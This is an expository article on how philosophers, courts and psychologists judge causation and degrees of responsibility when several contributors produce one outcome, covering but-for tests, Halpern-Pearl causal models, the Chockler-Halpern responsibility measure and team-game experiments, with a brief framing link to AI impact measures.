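# How people assign causation and responsibility when several contributors produce one outcome, and what this means for AI impact measures

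## Outcomes with more than one cause

Causal attribution is the judgment that a particular event or person's action brought about a particular outcome. It draws on general causal knowledge, but someone can accept that smoking causes cancer and still doubt that Joe's smoking caused his cancer. Philosophers and computer scientists call a claim about a single case, such as Joe's, a claim of actual causation. Courts, accident investigators and historians routinely make such claims.

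Causation and responsibility are difficult to judge when several people contribute to one outcome. The outcome may have needed every contribution, any one of them may have been enough, or one person may have acted just before another would have. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over such cases, and psychologists now run experiments on how ordinary people judge them. The problem also matters in AI safety, where an impact measure penalizes an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The measure's designer has to decide how much of a change to attribute to the system when others helped produce it.

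### Two valves and one tank

Two workers, Ann and Ben, each control a valve that feeds the same tank. Both open their valves and the tank overflows. How each of them contributed to the overflow depends on the drain. If it can carry off the water from one valve but not from two, the tank overflows only when both valves are open. If it is too narrow even for one valve, either valve alone is enough to make the tank overflow.

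Let A = 1 if Ann opens her valve and A = 0 if she leaves it shut. Let B be the same for Ben, and let O = 1 if the tank overflows and O = 0 if it doesn't. With the wide drain, the tank overflows only if both valves are open, so O = A AND B. With the narrow drain, one open valve is enough, so O = A OR B.

| Ann's valve | Ben's valve | O = A AND B | O = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | overflow | overflow |
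| open | shut | no overflow | overflow |
| shut | open | no overflow | overflow |
| shut | shut | no overflow | no overflow |

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write the same two rules as arithmetic. In their example, either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to start a forest fire, but when the wood is wet, it takes both. OR is the larger of the two values, max(A, B), and AND is the smaller, min(A, B). A structure that follows the AND rule is called conjunctive, and one that follows the OR rule is called disjunctive. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, give everyday examples. A human pyramid is conjunctive because it stands only if no acrobat slips, and a quiz team is disjunctive because it scores if any member knows the answer.

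The label applies to a particular outcome, and it changes when we consider the opposite outcome. With the wide drain, an overflow happens only if both workers open their valves, but either worker alone can keep the floor dry by leaving a valve shut.

### The but-for test

The most familiar test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the contribution. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In philosophy, the idea goes back to a remark by David Hume in 1748, and David Lewis built the best-known modern theory on it in 1973. The test is appealing because a cause ought to make a difference. If the tank would have overflowed anyway, it seems odd to attribute the overflow to Ann.

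Suppose both valves are open and the AND rule holds. Without Ann's contribution there is no overflow (the third row of the table), so Ann is a cause. Ben is a cause for the same reason. This is joint causation, in which the outcome needs both contributions.

Now suppose the OR rule holds. Without Ann's water, Ben's would still flood the floor, and without Ben's, Ann's would. By the but-for test, then, neither worker caused the overflow, even though all the water came through their two valves. This is the puzzle of overdetermination, in which two or more contributions actually occur and each was enough for the outcome.

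*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, describes two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, when either match would be enough to burn it down. Under a purely counterfactual test, neither arsonist's match is a cause of the fire, but the fact that at least one of them dropped a match is. Likewise, "Ann or Ben opened a valve" passes the test, although "Ann opened a valve" and "Ben opened a valve" each fail it. This result is correct, but it is little help to a supervisor who wants to know whether Ann bears any responsibility.

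A defender of the test can describe the outcome more precisely. Two open valves fill a tank faster than one, so without Ann the tank would have overflowed a little later, and the overflow at that exact time did depend on her. Lagnado and colleagues find this unconvincing because such details usually don't change the outcome people care about, such as a wet floor or a victim's death. The more precise description would also make a leaf in the drain a cause if it made the tank overflow a second earlier.

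Courts depart from the test when two culpable people each do enough to produce a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Anglo-American law universally holds both liable, and it almost always holds a person liable even when the other sufficient factor was a natural event such as an avalanche. Courts mostly hold neither person liable, however, when the harm comes from two omissions that were each sufficient. Suppose both valves are already open, each worker has a duty to shut one, and neither does. With the narrow drain, each failure is enough for the flood, just as each opening was before. The equation is the same in both cases, which suggests that verdicts depend on more than the equation.

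The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one contribution brings about the outcome and cuts off another that would have brought it about. For example, Ben is about to open his valve but leaves it shut when he sees water already pouring from Ann's. If Ann had done nothing, Ben would have flooded the tank, so the overflow does not depend on Ann. Yet hardly anyone would hesitate to say that Ann caused it. The law likewise imposes liability for the preempting factor but not for the preempted one.

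In Lewis's standard example, there are two assassins, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. Lewis traced a chain of dependence through an intermediate event. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already given up, so the death depends on that bullet, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired it. The water from Ann's valve can serve as the same kind of intermediate step. This solution doesn't work for overdetermination, because both streams reach the tank and neither cause cuts off the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis thought such cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because, in his view, people have no clear judgments about them. Experiments can test whether he was right about people's judgments.

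### Structural causal models

Most current formal and psychological work on these cases uses structural causal models. These consist of variables, which represent things that could have turned out differently, and equations, which give each variable's value from the values of its causes. The equations work in only one direction, so flooding a tank with a hose does not open a valve, even if opening the valve can flood the tank. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The but-for test then consists of setting A to 0 and recalculating O.

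The preemption case needs one more equation. Let R = 1 if Ben is ready to open his valve. Ben acts only if he is ready and Ann has not acted, so B = R AND NOT A. As before, O = A OR B. In the actual case, A = 1 and R = 1, so B = 0 and O = 1. If A were 0, B would be 1 and O would still be 1. The test fails because Ben would have acted if Ann had not.

Halpern and Pearl use these models to loosen the test. On their definition, a contribution is a cause if the outcome depends on it in the actual situation or in some permitted variation of that situation. For the overdetermined flood, set B to 0 and ask the question again. The overflow now depends on Ann, so she is a cause, and by the same argument so is Ben. For the preempted flood, hold B at its actual value of 0 and then remove Ann's contribution; the floor stays dry, so she is a cause here too. Ben's readiness is not. To make the overflow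 depend on it, one would have to shut Ann's valve, and the definition excludes variations that interfere with the process actually at work. (Counting how many changes it takes to reach a suitable variation gives a graded measure of responsibility.)

Accounts of causation disagree about what counts as a cause when two events are both needed for an outcome (the AND rule) or when either is enough (the OR rule). *What caused what?* (2017) proposes that the cause is the pair of events under AND, and one event or the other under OR, though nothing determines which. Halpern and Pearl's original definition makes each event a separate cause under both rules. Halpern's later revision keeps the separate causes under AND but makes the pair the cause under OR, which is nearly the reverse of the 2017 proposal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that no agreed account, formal or cognitive,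 yet captures all the nuances of overdetermination and preemption. Psychologists therefore have no agreed standard for deciding whether people's judgments are correct.

The verdicts also depend on which variables a modeler includes. The engineer who fitted a narrow drain cannot count as a cause of the flood if the model has no variable for the drain. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage, since many real disputes about causation are about which model best describes the situation.

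### Four questions about one outcome

Two people can agree on every equation and still give different answers about Ann, because they may be answering different questions. One question is whether her action was a cause at all, and another is whether it was *the* cause, or the more important one. Psychologists use the term causal selection for singling out one cause from several, which people do even when every candidate passes the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot weather while she is away and her neighbor fails to water them. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbor had watered them. Some philosophers nevertheless count the weather as a cause but not the neighbor's neglect, and others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people call something "the" cause when it seems to them the best of several, and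 that what is normal affects the ranking.

Ann's responsibility for the flood is a matter of degree, and the contributors' degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total. Lagnado and colleagues point out that courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence merely because there were accomplices. Blame also depends on what Ann knew, what she intended, and whether she had a justification. If a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient dies from a rare and wholly unexpected allergic reaction, the doctor has caused the death but is not to blame for it.

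People can easily confuse the question of what caused an outcome with the question of who is responsible for it. Lawyers add a further causal requirement, *proximate cause*, to cause in fact. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes the legal realists' view that a court asking about proximate cause is really asking whether the defendant should bear responsibility. Participants in an experiment may similarly answer a question about causation with an opinion about blame.

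Lagnado and colleagues open with a case in which different ways of judging causation give different answers. In May 2008 Mark Saunders, a London barrister who had been drinking, fired a shotgun from the windows of his home. After a five-hour siege he pointed the gun towards the police, and marksmen shot him dead. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each enough to kill him by itself. Lagnado and colleagues model the event as three marksmen firing under an OR rule, in which any one shot is enough to cause death. No single shot caused the death by the but-for test, because the other two would still have killed him. But the post-mortem listed all three wounds as causes, and Halpern and Pearl's definition also counts each shot as a cause, because the death would have depended on that shot if the other two marksmen had held their fire.

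*Questions the barrister inquest jury answered* (Greenwood, 2010) reports that, for each of the three fatal wounds, the jury found the shot was probably lawful, fired in necessary and reasonable defense of the officers or someone else. The marksmen therefore caused the death but were not at fault. The jury also found three failings in the police operation: commanders should have given more thought to letting Saunders's wife or a friend contact him, two command roles were unclear, and the police gave too little weight to his vulnerability. The jury answered no when asked whether each failing had contributed to the death, so it identified faults that it did not consider causes. That conclusion rests on a counterfactual his family disputed, since they believed contact with his wife could have changed the outcome.

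Saunders's own causal role was clearer than his intention. In the model, his aiming the gun passes the but-for test, which each individual shot fails. But the jury was not sure whether he had meant to make the police kill him.

The case is more useful for illustrating the distinctions than for showing how people think, because the jurors answered separate questions about cause and fault and had been told beforehand that they could not return a verdict of unlawful killing, as Hughes (2010) reported in *Shots that killed gun-wielding barrister were fired lawfully, inquest rules*. If they had simply been asked who was responsible, they might have distinguished less clearly between cause and fault.

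### How experimenters collect the judgments

Many experiments use vignettes, short written stories like the one about Ann and Ben. They are easy to produce, and an experimenter can change one detail, such as whether Ben had permission, while keeping the rest the same. Their weakness is that readers fill in what the story leaves out. Lagnado and colleagues note that two people who build different causal models of the same scenario can legitimately disagree about responsibility.

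Team games reduce that freedom by stating the rule. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's triangle game, a participant and three hypothetical teammates estimate under time pressure how many triangles a complex figure contains. For one group of participants, the rule was disjunctive, so the team won if at least one player was exactly right. For another, it was conjunctive, so all four players had to come within two of the correct number. For a third group, the four errors had to add up to six or less. In the dot-clicking game, a player must click a dot a certain number of times before time runs out, and the dot jumps after every click. Participants try the task themselves and then judge other people's teams. Because each player either passes or fails, the experimenter can combine the players in any structure. For instance, a team might win only if C and D both succeed along with at least one of A and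 B.

To study how people judge physical causes, researchers show participants animations of one object striking another and ask whether the first object caused what followed. In some of these studies, they have also tracked eye movements and found that people look along both the path an object took and the path it would have taken without the collision.

Participants usually answer by moving a slider, from 0 to 10 in the triangle game and from "not at all" to "very much" in later work. They can set each slider independently, so their ratings for Ann and Ben don't have to add up to 100 percent, and the experimenter can test whether people treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. The wording beside the slider matters just as much, because a participant who rates Ann as highly responsible might not call her the main cause.

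## How close a contributor was to changing the outcome

When both valves are open and the drain is narrow, the floor would still get wet if Ann shut hers. If Ben had left his valve shut, though, the overflow would have depended on Ann alone. A contributor is *pivotal* when the outcome would have been different if that contributor had acted differently, so Ann is one change away from being pivotal. Computer scientists have based a measure of responsibility on the number of changes needed to make a contributor pivotal, and psychologists have tested whether people's judgments of credit and blame follow it.

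### Which changes to permit

In Halpern and Pearl's definition, a cause only has to be pivotal under some permitted change to the other facts. Deciding which changes to permit is hard, because permitting all of them would count factors that had nothing to do with the outcome as causes.

In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy. A definition with no limits on such hypothetical changes would therefore make Billy's throw a cause of the breakage, even though his rock never touched the intact bottle.

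A model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) does not distinguish the two, since its equation is the same OR rule as the narrow drain's. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's does. To test a candidate cause, the modeler changes the values of some variables off the path from the candidate to the outcome. Under those values, removing the candidate must remove the outcome. Restoring the candidate must bring the outcome back, even if any of the variables on the path are reset to their actual values.

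Suzy's throw passes the test for being a cause, because without Billy's throw, the bottle breaks if she throws and stays whole if she doesn't. To test Billy's throw, the modeler removes Suzy's, and the bottle then breaks only if Billy throws. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and when the modeler resets the variable for that hit to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even if he throws. His throw is therefore not a cause.

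Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concludes from the example that anyone who argues that one shot killed the victim and another did not must point to a fact that differs between the two stories, such as the side from which the bullet entered.

The limits on permitted changes have needed several revisions. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) recounts that Hopkins and Pearl found the original limits too liberal, and that Halpern and Pearl tightened them in 2005. Other counterexamples followed, and some involve more than the equations. Suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, which is the OR rule again. Most people would not say that the antidote saved the victim, but a definition based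 only on the equations has to treat the antidote the same way as Ann's valve.

Halpern and Hitchcock respond by permitting a change only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. People do not normally poison coffee, so the modeler is not allowed to imagine the poisoning that would make the antidote matter. Halpern concedes that this rule lets a modeler defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal.

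*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a simpler rule, under which the modeler may hold other facts fixed at their actual values but may not change them. Suzy still counts as a cause, because the bottle survives if she does not throw and the modeler holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock does not hit it. Under this revision, only the pair counts as a cause in the narrow-drain case, because the modeler can no longer imagine Ben's valve shut. Halpern calls each member of the pair "part of a cause" and suggests that this is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech. He also says he knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

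### The degree of responsibility

The original definition makes Ann a cause of the flood with either drain. It therefore misses a difference that many people feel between being indispensable and being one of several. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture this difference with a number. Let N be the smallest number of changes to the other facts that would make a contributor pivotal. The contributor's degree of responsibility is then

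1 / (1 + N)

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause at all. A contributor who is already pivotal needs no changes, so N = 0 and the degree is 1.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner takes it 6–5, each of the six supporters is pivotal, because one switched vote would have reversed the result. Each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter could have reversed it. Five others must switch before the count stands at 6–5 and the remaining supporters become pivotal, so N = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote the figure falls to 1/501. (Voting experiments in 2026 examined something this calculation leaves out, the influence that one voter has on others.)

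With both of the tank's valves open and a wide drain (AND), shutting either valve prevents the overflow, so Ann and Ben each have a degree of 1. With a narrow drain instead (OR), one valve must be shut before shutting the other prevents the overflow, so N = 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. By the same reasoning, Lagnado and colleagues give each of the three marksmen who shot Mark Saunders a degree of 1/3 for his death, and Saunders's own act of aiming the gun a degree of 1.

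These degrees need not sum to 1. They add up to 2 for the wide drain, 6 for the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the 11–0 vote, and they add up to 1 for the narrow drain only by coincidence. Lagnado and colleagues connect this lack of a fixed total with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully, though not solely, responsible for what they did together.

The dispute about which changes are permitted also affects the degree of responsibility. In the preempted flood, Ben is ready to open his valve but leaves it shut when he sees Ann's water. If the modeler may hold Ben's valve shut while removing Ann's water, Ann is pivotal with no further changes and has a degree of 1. But Ben would have opened his valve if Ann's water hadn't been there, so holding it shut may seem unreasonable. If it isn't permitted, the modeler has to suppose that Ben was never ready, which is one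 change, and Ann's degree drops to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two values for Suzy.

They distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what the person believed. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible before acting. Suppose Ann is certain that Ben will open his valve but thinks the two drains equally likely. Her degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, whichever drain the tank has. A court might instead use the beliefs she should have had, for instance if the drain's width was written on the tank.

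Chockler and Halpern also saw a use for the measure outside psychology, in checking computer programs and designing fault-tolerant systems. If any one of three components is enough for a system to work, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two. A low degree is desirable here because it means the system doesn't depend on any single component.

Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and lists alternatives. Responsibility might fall faster, as 1/2^N, or some changes might count for more than others. One of his examples shows how much the degree depends on what counts as a change. Two voters back the same candidate, one with a bloc of eight votes and the other with a bloc of three. If nobody can split a bloc, the smaller voter can never affect the outcome and has a degree of 0. If blocs can be split, a single change to the larger voter's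 ballot, such as dividing it 4–4, makes the smaller voter pivotal and raises the degree to 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand.

### The triangle game

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) were the first to test the measure against people's judgments, in *Spreading the blame*. Their 69 participants each played ten rounds of the triangle game with three computer players. In each round, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a diagram, then saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the win or loss from 0 to 10. Each participant played under one of the three team rules: Sum (errors totaling six or less), Max (no error larger than two) or Min (at least one exact answer).

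Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three models. The matching model ignores the team rule: a player's responsibility for a loss equals the player's error, and for a win it is ten minus the error. The counterfactual model applies the but-for test and gives 10 to pivotal players and 0 to everyone else. The structural model is Chockler and Halpern's measure multiplied by ten. Here are their predictions for a loss under Max, when two players missed by more than two:

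| Model | John (missed by 4) | Toby (missed by 3) | Mark (missed by 2) | Kathy (missed by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the counterfactual model, nobody is to blame, because either John's or Toby's error alone would have lost the round. The structural model gives each of them a score of 5, because one change to the other player's answer would have made either pivotal.

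The structural model fitted best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, against 0.46 for the counterfactual model (the but-for test) and 0.42 for the matching model. The structural model fitted best for 52 participants and the matching model for the other 17, while the counterfactual model fitted best for none. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, so a good deal else influenced them.

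The most relevant rounds are the overdetermined ones, which Lagnado and colleagues later analyzed separately. A win is overdetermined under Min when two or more answers are exact, and a loss is overdetermined under Max when two or more errors exceed the limit. Credit for those wins and blame for those losses fell as N rose, but neither fell to zero, although the but-for test implies that both should be zero. People evidently hold contributors responsible in the cases that David Lewis thought too unclear to test a theory.

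### Substitutes and complements

A much simpler account predicts the same decline. People may treat responsibility as a fixed sum and divide it equally among everyone who failed, or everyone who succeeded, regardless of the team rule. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term familiar from research on bystanders who do not help a victim. If two players give an exact answer under Min, equal division also gives each of them half the credit. Alternatively, participants may have used the other players' scores to judge how hard the task was, and blamed a player less for failing when everyone else failed too.

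The triangle game could not separate these explanations because all four players had the same role. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) gave players different roles. In its first experiment, 83 education students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two chefs each made a starter, one made the main course and one made the dessert. The team succeeded if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good.

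The starter chefs are A and B, the main-course chef is C and the dessert chef is D. A and B are *substitutes*, because only one of them needs to succeed. A and C are *complements*, because A's success is useful only if C succeeds. In this example, the team has failed and A's starter was bad. If everyone else failed too, C and D must change before A is pivotal, so N = 2. If B had succeeded, B would also have to change to a failure, so N = 3 and A's blame should fall. If C had succeeded instead, only D would have to change, so N = 1 and A's blame should rise. Equal division predicts that A's blame will rise by the same amount whichever colleague succeeds, because three people now share it instead of four.

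The second experiment used the same structure with the dot-clicking game and 61 psychology students at University College London. Zultan and colleagues added a case in which C and D both succeeded, which makes A pivotal. The predictions and average ratings of A's blame were as follows:

| Who succeeded | N for A | 1/(1+N) | Equal division | Experiment 1 (seven-point scale) | Experiment 2 (0 to 10) |
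|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B, A's substitute | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C, A's complement | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 6.95 |

In both experiments, participants blamed A less when the substitute succeeded. Equal division predicts that they would blame A more, and so does the idea that a colleague's success makes the task look easier. Participants also blamed A less when B succeeded than when C did, even though the same number of people failed in each case, so they must have considered how the contributions combined.

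In the third experiment, forty people recruited online in the United States judged a team that won if D succeeded and either C succeeded or both A and B did. This reversed the earlier roles, so B was now A's complement and C was A's substitute. On a scale from 0 to 20, A's blame was 13.00 when everyone failed, 12.08 when B succeeded and 8.13 when C succeeded. The substitute's success again reduced A's blame, even though a different player filled that role.

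The results for complements are weaker. The success of one complement did not significantly raise A's blame in any of the three experiments, although N fell from 2 to 1 each time. Blame rose only in the second experiment, when both complements succeeded and A became pivotal. It went from 5.75 to 6.95, while the formula predicts that it should triple. People's ratings follow the structure of the team more reliably than they follow N. The 2016 survey *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* claims only that the measure matches people's judgments "at a qualitative level", and these data support no more than that.

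The ratings also show little sign that participants divided a fixed amount of blame among the players. When all four players failed in the third experiment, their average blame ratings added up to about 61, though each player could receive at most 20. Participants rated each player on an independent slider, so this total does not rule out some division of blame, but they clearly did not feel that they had to spare the others if they blamed D heavily.

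### More than one path

When all four players failed in the first two experiments, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the original measure gives N = 2 for everyone. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways each player could have become pivotal. A had only one way, which required both C and D to succeed, while D had two, because C could have succeeded along with either A or B.

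In their multiple-paths model, each such way is a path, and a path counts only if it contains no unnecessary change. (A, B and C all succeeding would make D pivotal, but one of the two starters is superfluous, so this path does not count.) If there are k paths, and they need n₁, n₂, … , nₖ changes, the model replaces N with

N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ)

and then calculates 1/(1+N) as before. Engineers combine electrical resistors in parallel with the same formula, and the effect is similar: an extra path always makes N smaller, and a short path matters more than a long one. With a single path, the formula gives the original N, so Ann and Ben keep their degrees of 1/2 with the narrow drain.

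For D in the cooking show, both paths to being pivotal need two changes. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so N = 1 and D's degree is 1/2, while A's remains 1/3. Zultan and colleagues designed the third experiment to test a new prediction. When everyone fails in that experiment, D becomes pivotal if C succeeds, which takes one change, or if A and B both succeed, which takes two. The sum is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so N = 2/3 and D's degree is 0.6. C has only one path, which needs one change, so C's degree is 1/2. A and B each have a degree of 1/3. The original measure would give C and D the same value.

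Participants ranked the players as the new model predicts. Average blame out of 20 was 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, 13.35 for B and 13.00 for A, and the model does not require A and B to differ. But some of the model's other predictions failed. D's blame should have risen when B succeeded, because the longer path was now shorter, but it did not change. D's ratings were already above 19, so they had almost no room to rise. C's blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded. No version of the model predicts this drop, though it fits the general pattern that a substitute's success reduces blame.

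Participants may have blamed D so heavily for a simpler reason. The team could not win without D, and participants could see that before the game began. This importance in advance, or *criticality*, would produce much the same ranking even if participants did not count paths.

### Errors that changed nothing

The count of changes treats a contributor as having either succeeded or failed, but participants in the triangle game also considered the size of the error. Under Max, a player who missed by four and a player who missed by three had both failed, and the team would still have lost if they had swapped scores. Lagnado and colleagues report that the larger error attracted more blame. In general, larger errors brought more blame for losses and less credit for wins, even when they made no difference to the result.

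Counting smaller changes might help. Suppose that under Max, Toby's answer is off by three and John, the only other player over the limit, is off by either three or five. If correcting one player counts as one change, Toby's N is 1 in both cases. If moving an answer by one triangle counts as one change, John needs one change in the first case and three in the second, so Toby's degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1/4, respectively. Toby's responsibility then depends on the size of John's error, but this does not explain why the size of Toby's own error matters.

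Lagnado and colleagues suggest also counting how many changes would stop a player from being pivotal. Suppose nobody gives an exact answer under Min, so every player is pivotal for the loss and has a degree of 1. A player who missed by one triangle was one step from winning the round, and a player who missed by five was five steps away. If blame grows with that distance, the second player deserves more, and participants did blame that player more. The suggestion came after these results, so the triangle game is not an independent test of it.

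*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes another experiment by the same researchers that separated performance from its effect more sharply. Participants judged teams of three athletes who performed one after another. Each athlete could score up to ten points, and the team needed 15 to qualify. The team was already out if the first two scored fewer than five points between them, and already through if they scored 15 or more. Even in these settled cases, participants gave the third athlete less blame for the team's failure, or more credit for its success, when that athlete scored high than when they scored low.

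One explanation is that people consider whether the performance would have mattered if things had gone a little differently. If the other athletes had done slightly worse, a high score from the third athlete would have saved the team, but a low score would not have. A low score is also ambiguous, because the athlete may have lacked ability or may have stopped trying after seeing that the result was settled.

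Responsibility ratings also depended on what the athlete knew. Participants held the third athlete less responsible when the result was already settled, but only if they had read that later athletes knew the earlier scores. If the athlete did not know the scores, a settled result did not affect the ratings, even though participants could see that the athlete could not change it. The degree of responsibility cannot explain this, because it depends only on the facts, not on what the athlete knew of them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame might explain it, because an athlete who has not seen the scores can still expect to be pivotal.

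## How important a contributor was before anyone acted

Suppose a man attacks a stranger in the street while several people watch. Any one of them could stop him, but nobody does. Each onlooker is therefore pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether there is one onlooker or twenty. Lagnado and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the strong intuition that a lone onlooker who does nothing is more responsible than one of many.

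They base the intuition on the bystander effect. In Darley and Latané's (1968) *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, participants overheard an epileptic seizure and believed that nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear it. Participants who thought others were listening felt less personal responsibility and took longer to report it. Other people's presence may matter only because they could help instead. Ploetner et al. found that five-year-olds helped an experimenter less when other bystanders were free to help, but not when they were stuck behind a barrier.

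These experiments show how responsible bystanders feel or how they behave, which may differ from how responsible other people hold them. The closest evidence on outside judges concerns harmful acts. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,002 people how much punishment various characters deserved. In one story, a climber notices that a harness is faulty and straps a friend into it anyway, alone or with two companions. When the victim died, participants recommended less punishment for a member of a group than for someone who acted alone, whether or not the death was intentional. When a deliberate attempt failed, acting in a group made no significant difference to the recommended punishment.

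### Looking forward and looking back

Lagnado and colleagues explain the onlooker case with a distinction from legal theory. *Retrospective* responsibility is accountability for past events, while *prospective* responsibility means a person's duties and tasks for the future. The legal theorist Peter Cane argues that the law holds people to account for the past only because they failed in a prospective responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues propose that ordinary judgments of past events also have a forward-looking part, which they call *criticality*: how important a person's contribution seems for the outcome before anyone has acted. The lone onlooker could have prevented the harm, and he also knew beforehand that preventing it depended on him alone.

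Pivotality and criticality can differ widely. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* (Lagnado and Gerstenberg, 2015) discusses Robert McDonald, who tied for a seat on a Kentucky city council in 2012 with 669 votes. His wife Katie, who worked nights, had woken up about ten minutes before the polls closed and asked him whether she should hurry over to vote. He told her that one vote wouldn't matter. Her vote would have been pivotal, but nobody had expected it to be, which may be one reason people hesitate to hold her responsible. She also had a good excuse, but she arguably had a duty to vote for her husband however small the chance that it would matter, and criticality does not measure such duties.

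### Three formulas for criticality

An obvious way to measure criticality is the chance that a person will be pivotal. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, trace this idea to Amnon Rapoport's work on public goods games. Each of n players decides whether to give up some money, and everyone receives a benefit if at least k of them do. A player is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. If each of the others contributes with probability p, the chance of this is

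C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k)

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from the other n − 1. With six players, four contributions required and p = 0.6, a player's *expected pivotality* is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.35.

In an OR team, one success is enough, so k = 1 and the formula reduces to (1−p)^(n−1). In an AND team, k = n and it reduces to p^(n−1). If each member succeeds half the time, both expressions equal (1/2)^(n−1), which is 1/2 for a team of two and 1/8 for a team of four. With two players, for example, a player makes a difference in the AND team only if the partner succeeds, and in the OR team only if the partner fails, and these are equally likely. But most people think a player is more critical in the AND team, which cannot win without that player. The formula handles the onlookers correctly, since each one's chance of being decisive falls as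 their number grows. It wrongly predicts the same decline for AND teams, though a larger AND team still needs every member.

Lagnado and colleagues suggest a simple heuristic instead. The team as a whole has a criticality of 1. Each member whose success is necessary also gets 1, while members who can substitute for one another split 1 equally. In the cooking show, the main-course and dessert chefs each get 1, and the two starter chefs each get 1/2.

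A third formula measures how much a member's failure reduces the team's chance of winning, relative to that chance if the member succeeds:

1 − P(win if the member fails) / P(win if the member succeeds)

Gerstenberg and colleagues' necessity model calculates a member's importance by dividing the team's chance of winning if that member fails by its chance if the member succeeds, then subtracting the result from 1. An AND team cannot win if any member fails, so each member's importance is 1. A two-person OR team is certain to win if A succeeds and has a one-half chance if A fails, because B may still succeed. A's importance is therefore 1 − 0.5/1 = 1/2.

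Lagnado and colleagues tested the heuristic and expected pivotality with 40 people recruited online. Before seeing any results, participants rated how critical player A was for the outcome in eight teams playing the dot-clicking game. The heuristic's values correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.62 for expected pivotality. The necessity model fits these ratings as well as the heuristic does, because the two give similar values for the teams in the experiment.

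### Expected credit

Gerstenberg and colleagues later compared these ideas with two others. In their *credit model*, A's importance is the probability that the team would have lost without A's success, given that it won. In their *blame model*, it is the probability that A's success would have saved the team, given that it lost. The average of the two, weighted by the team's chances of winning and losing, equals expected pivotality for AND and OR teams with equally able members.

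A two-person OR team wins in three of the four possible combinations of success and failure, and A is pivotal only in the one where B fails. If all four combinations are equally likely, A's expected credit is 1/3. A two-person AND team wins in only one combination, and A is pivotal in it, so A's expected credit is 1. The table gives the values for teams whose members each succeed half the time, and each model's correlation with the 2013 ratings.

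| Model | AND, two players | OR, two players | AND, four players | OR, four players | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pivotality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.62 |
| Heuristic | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.97 |
| Necessity | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.97 |
| Credit | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/15 | 0.97 |
| Blame | 1/3 | 1 | 1/15 | 1 | 0.10 |

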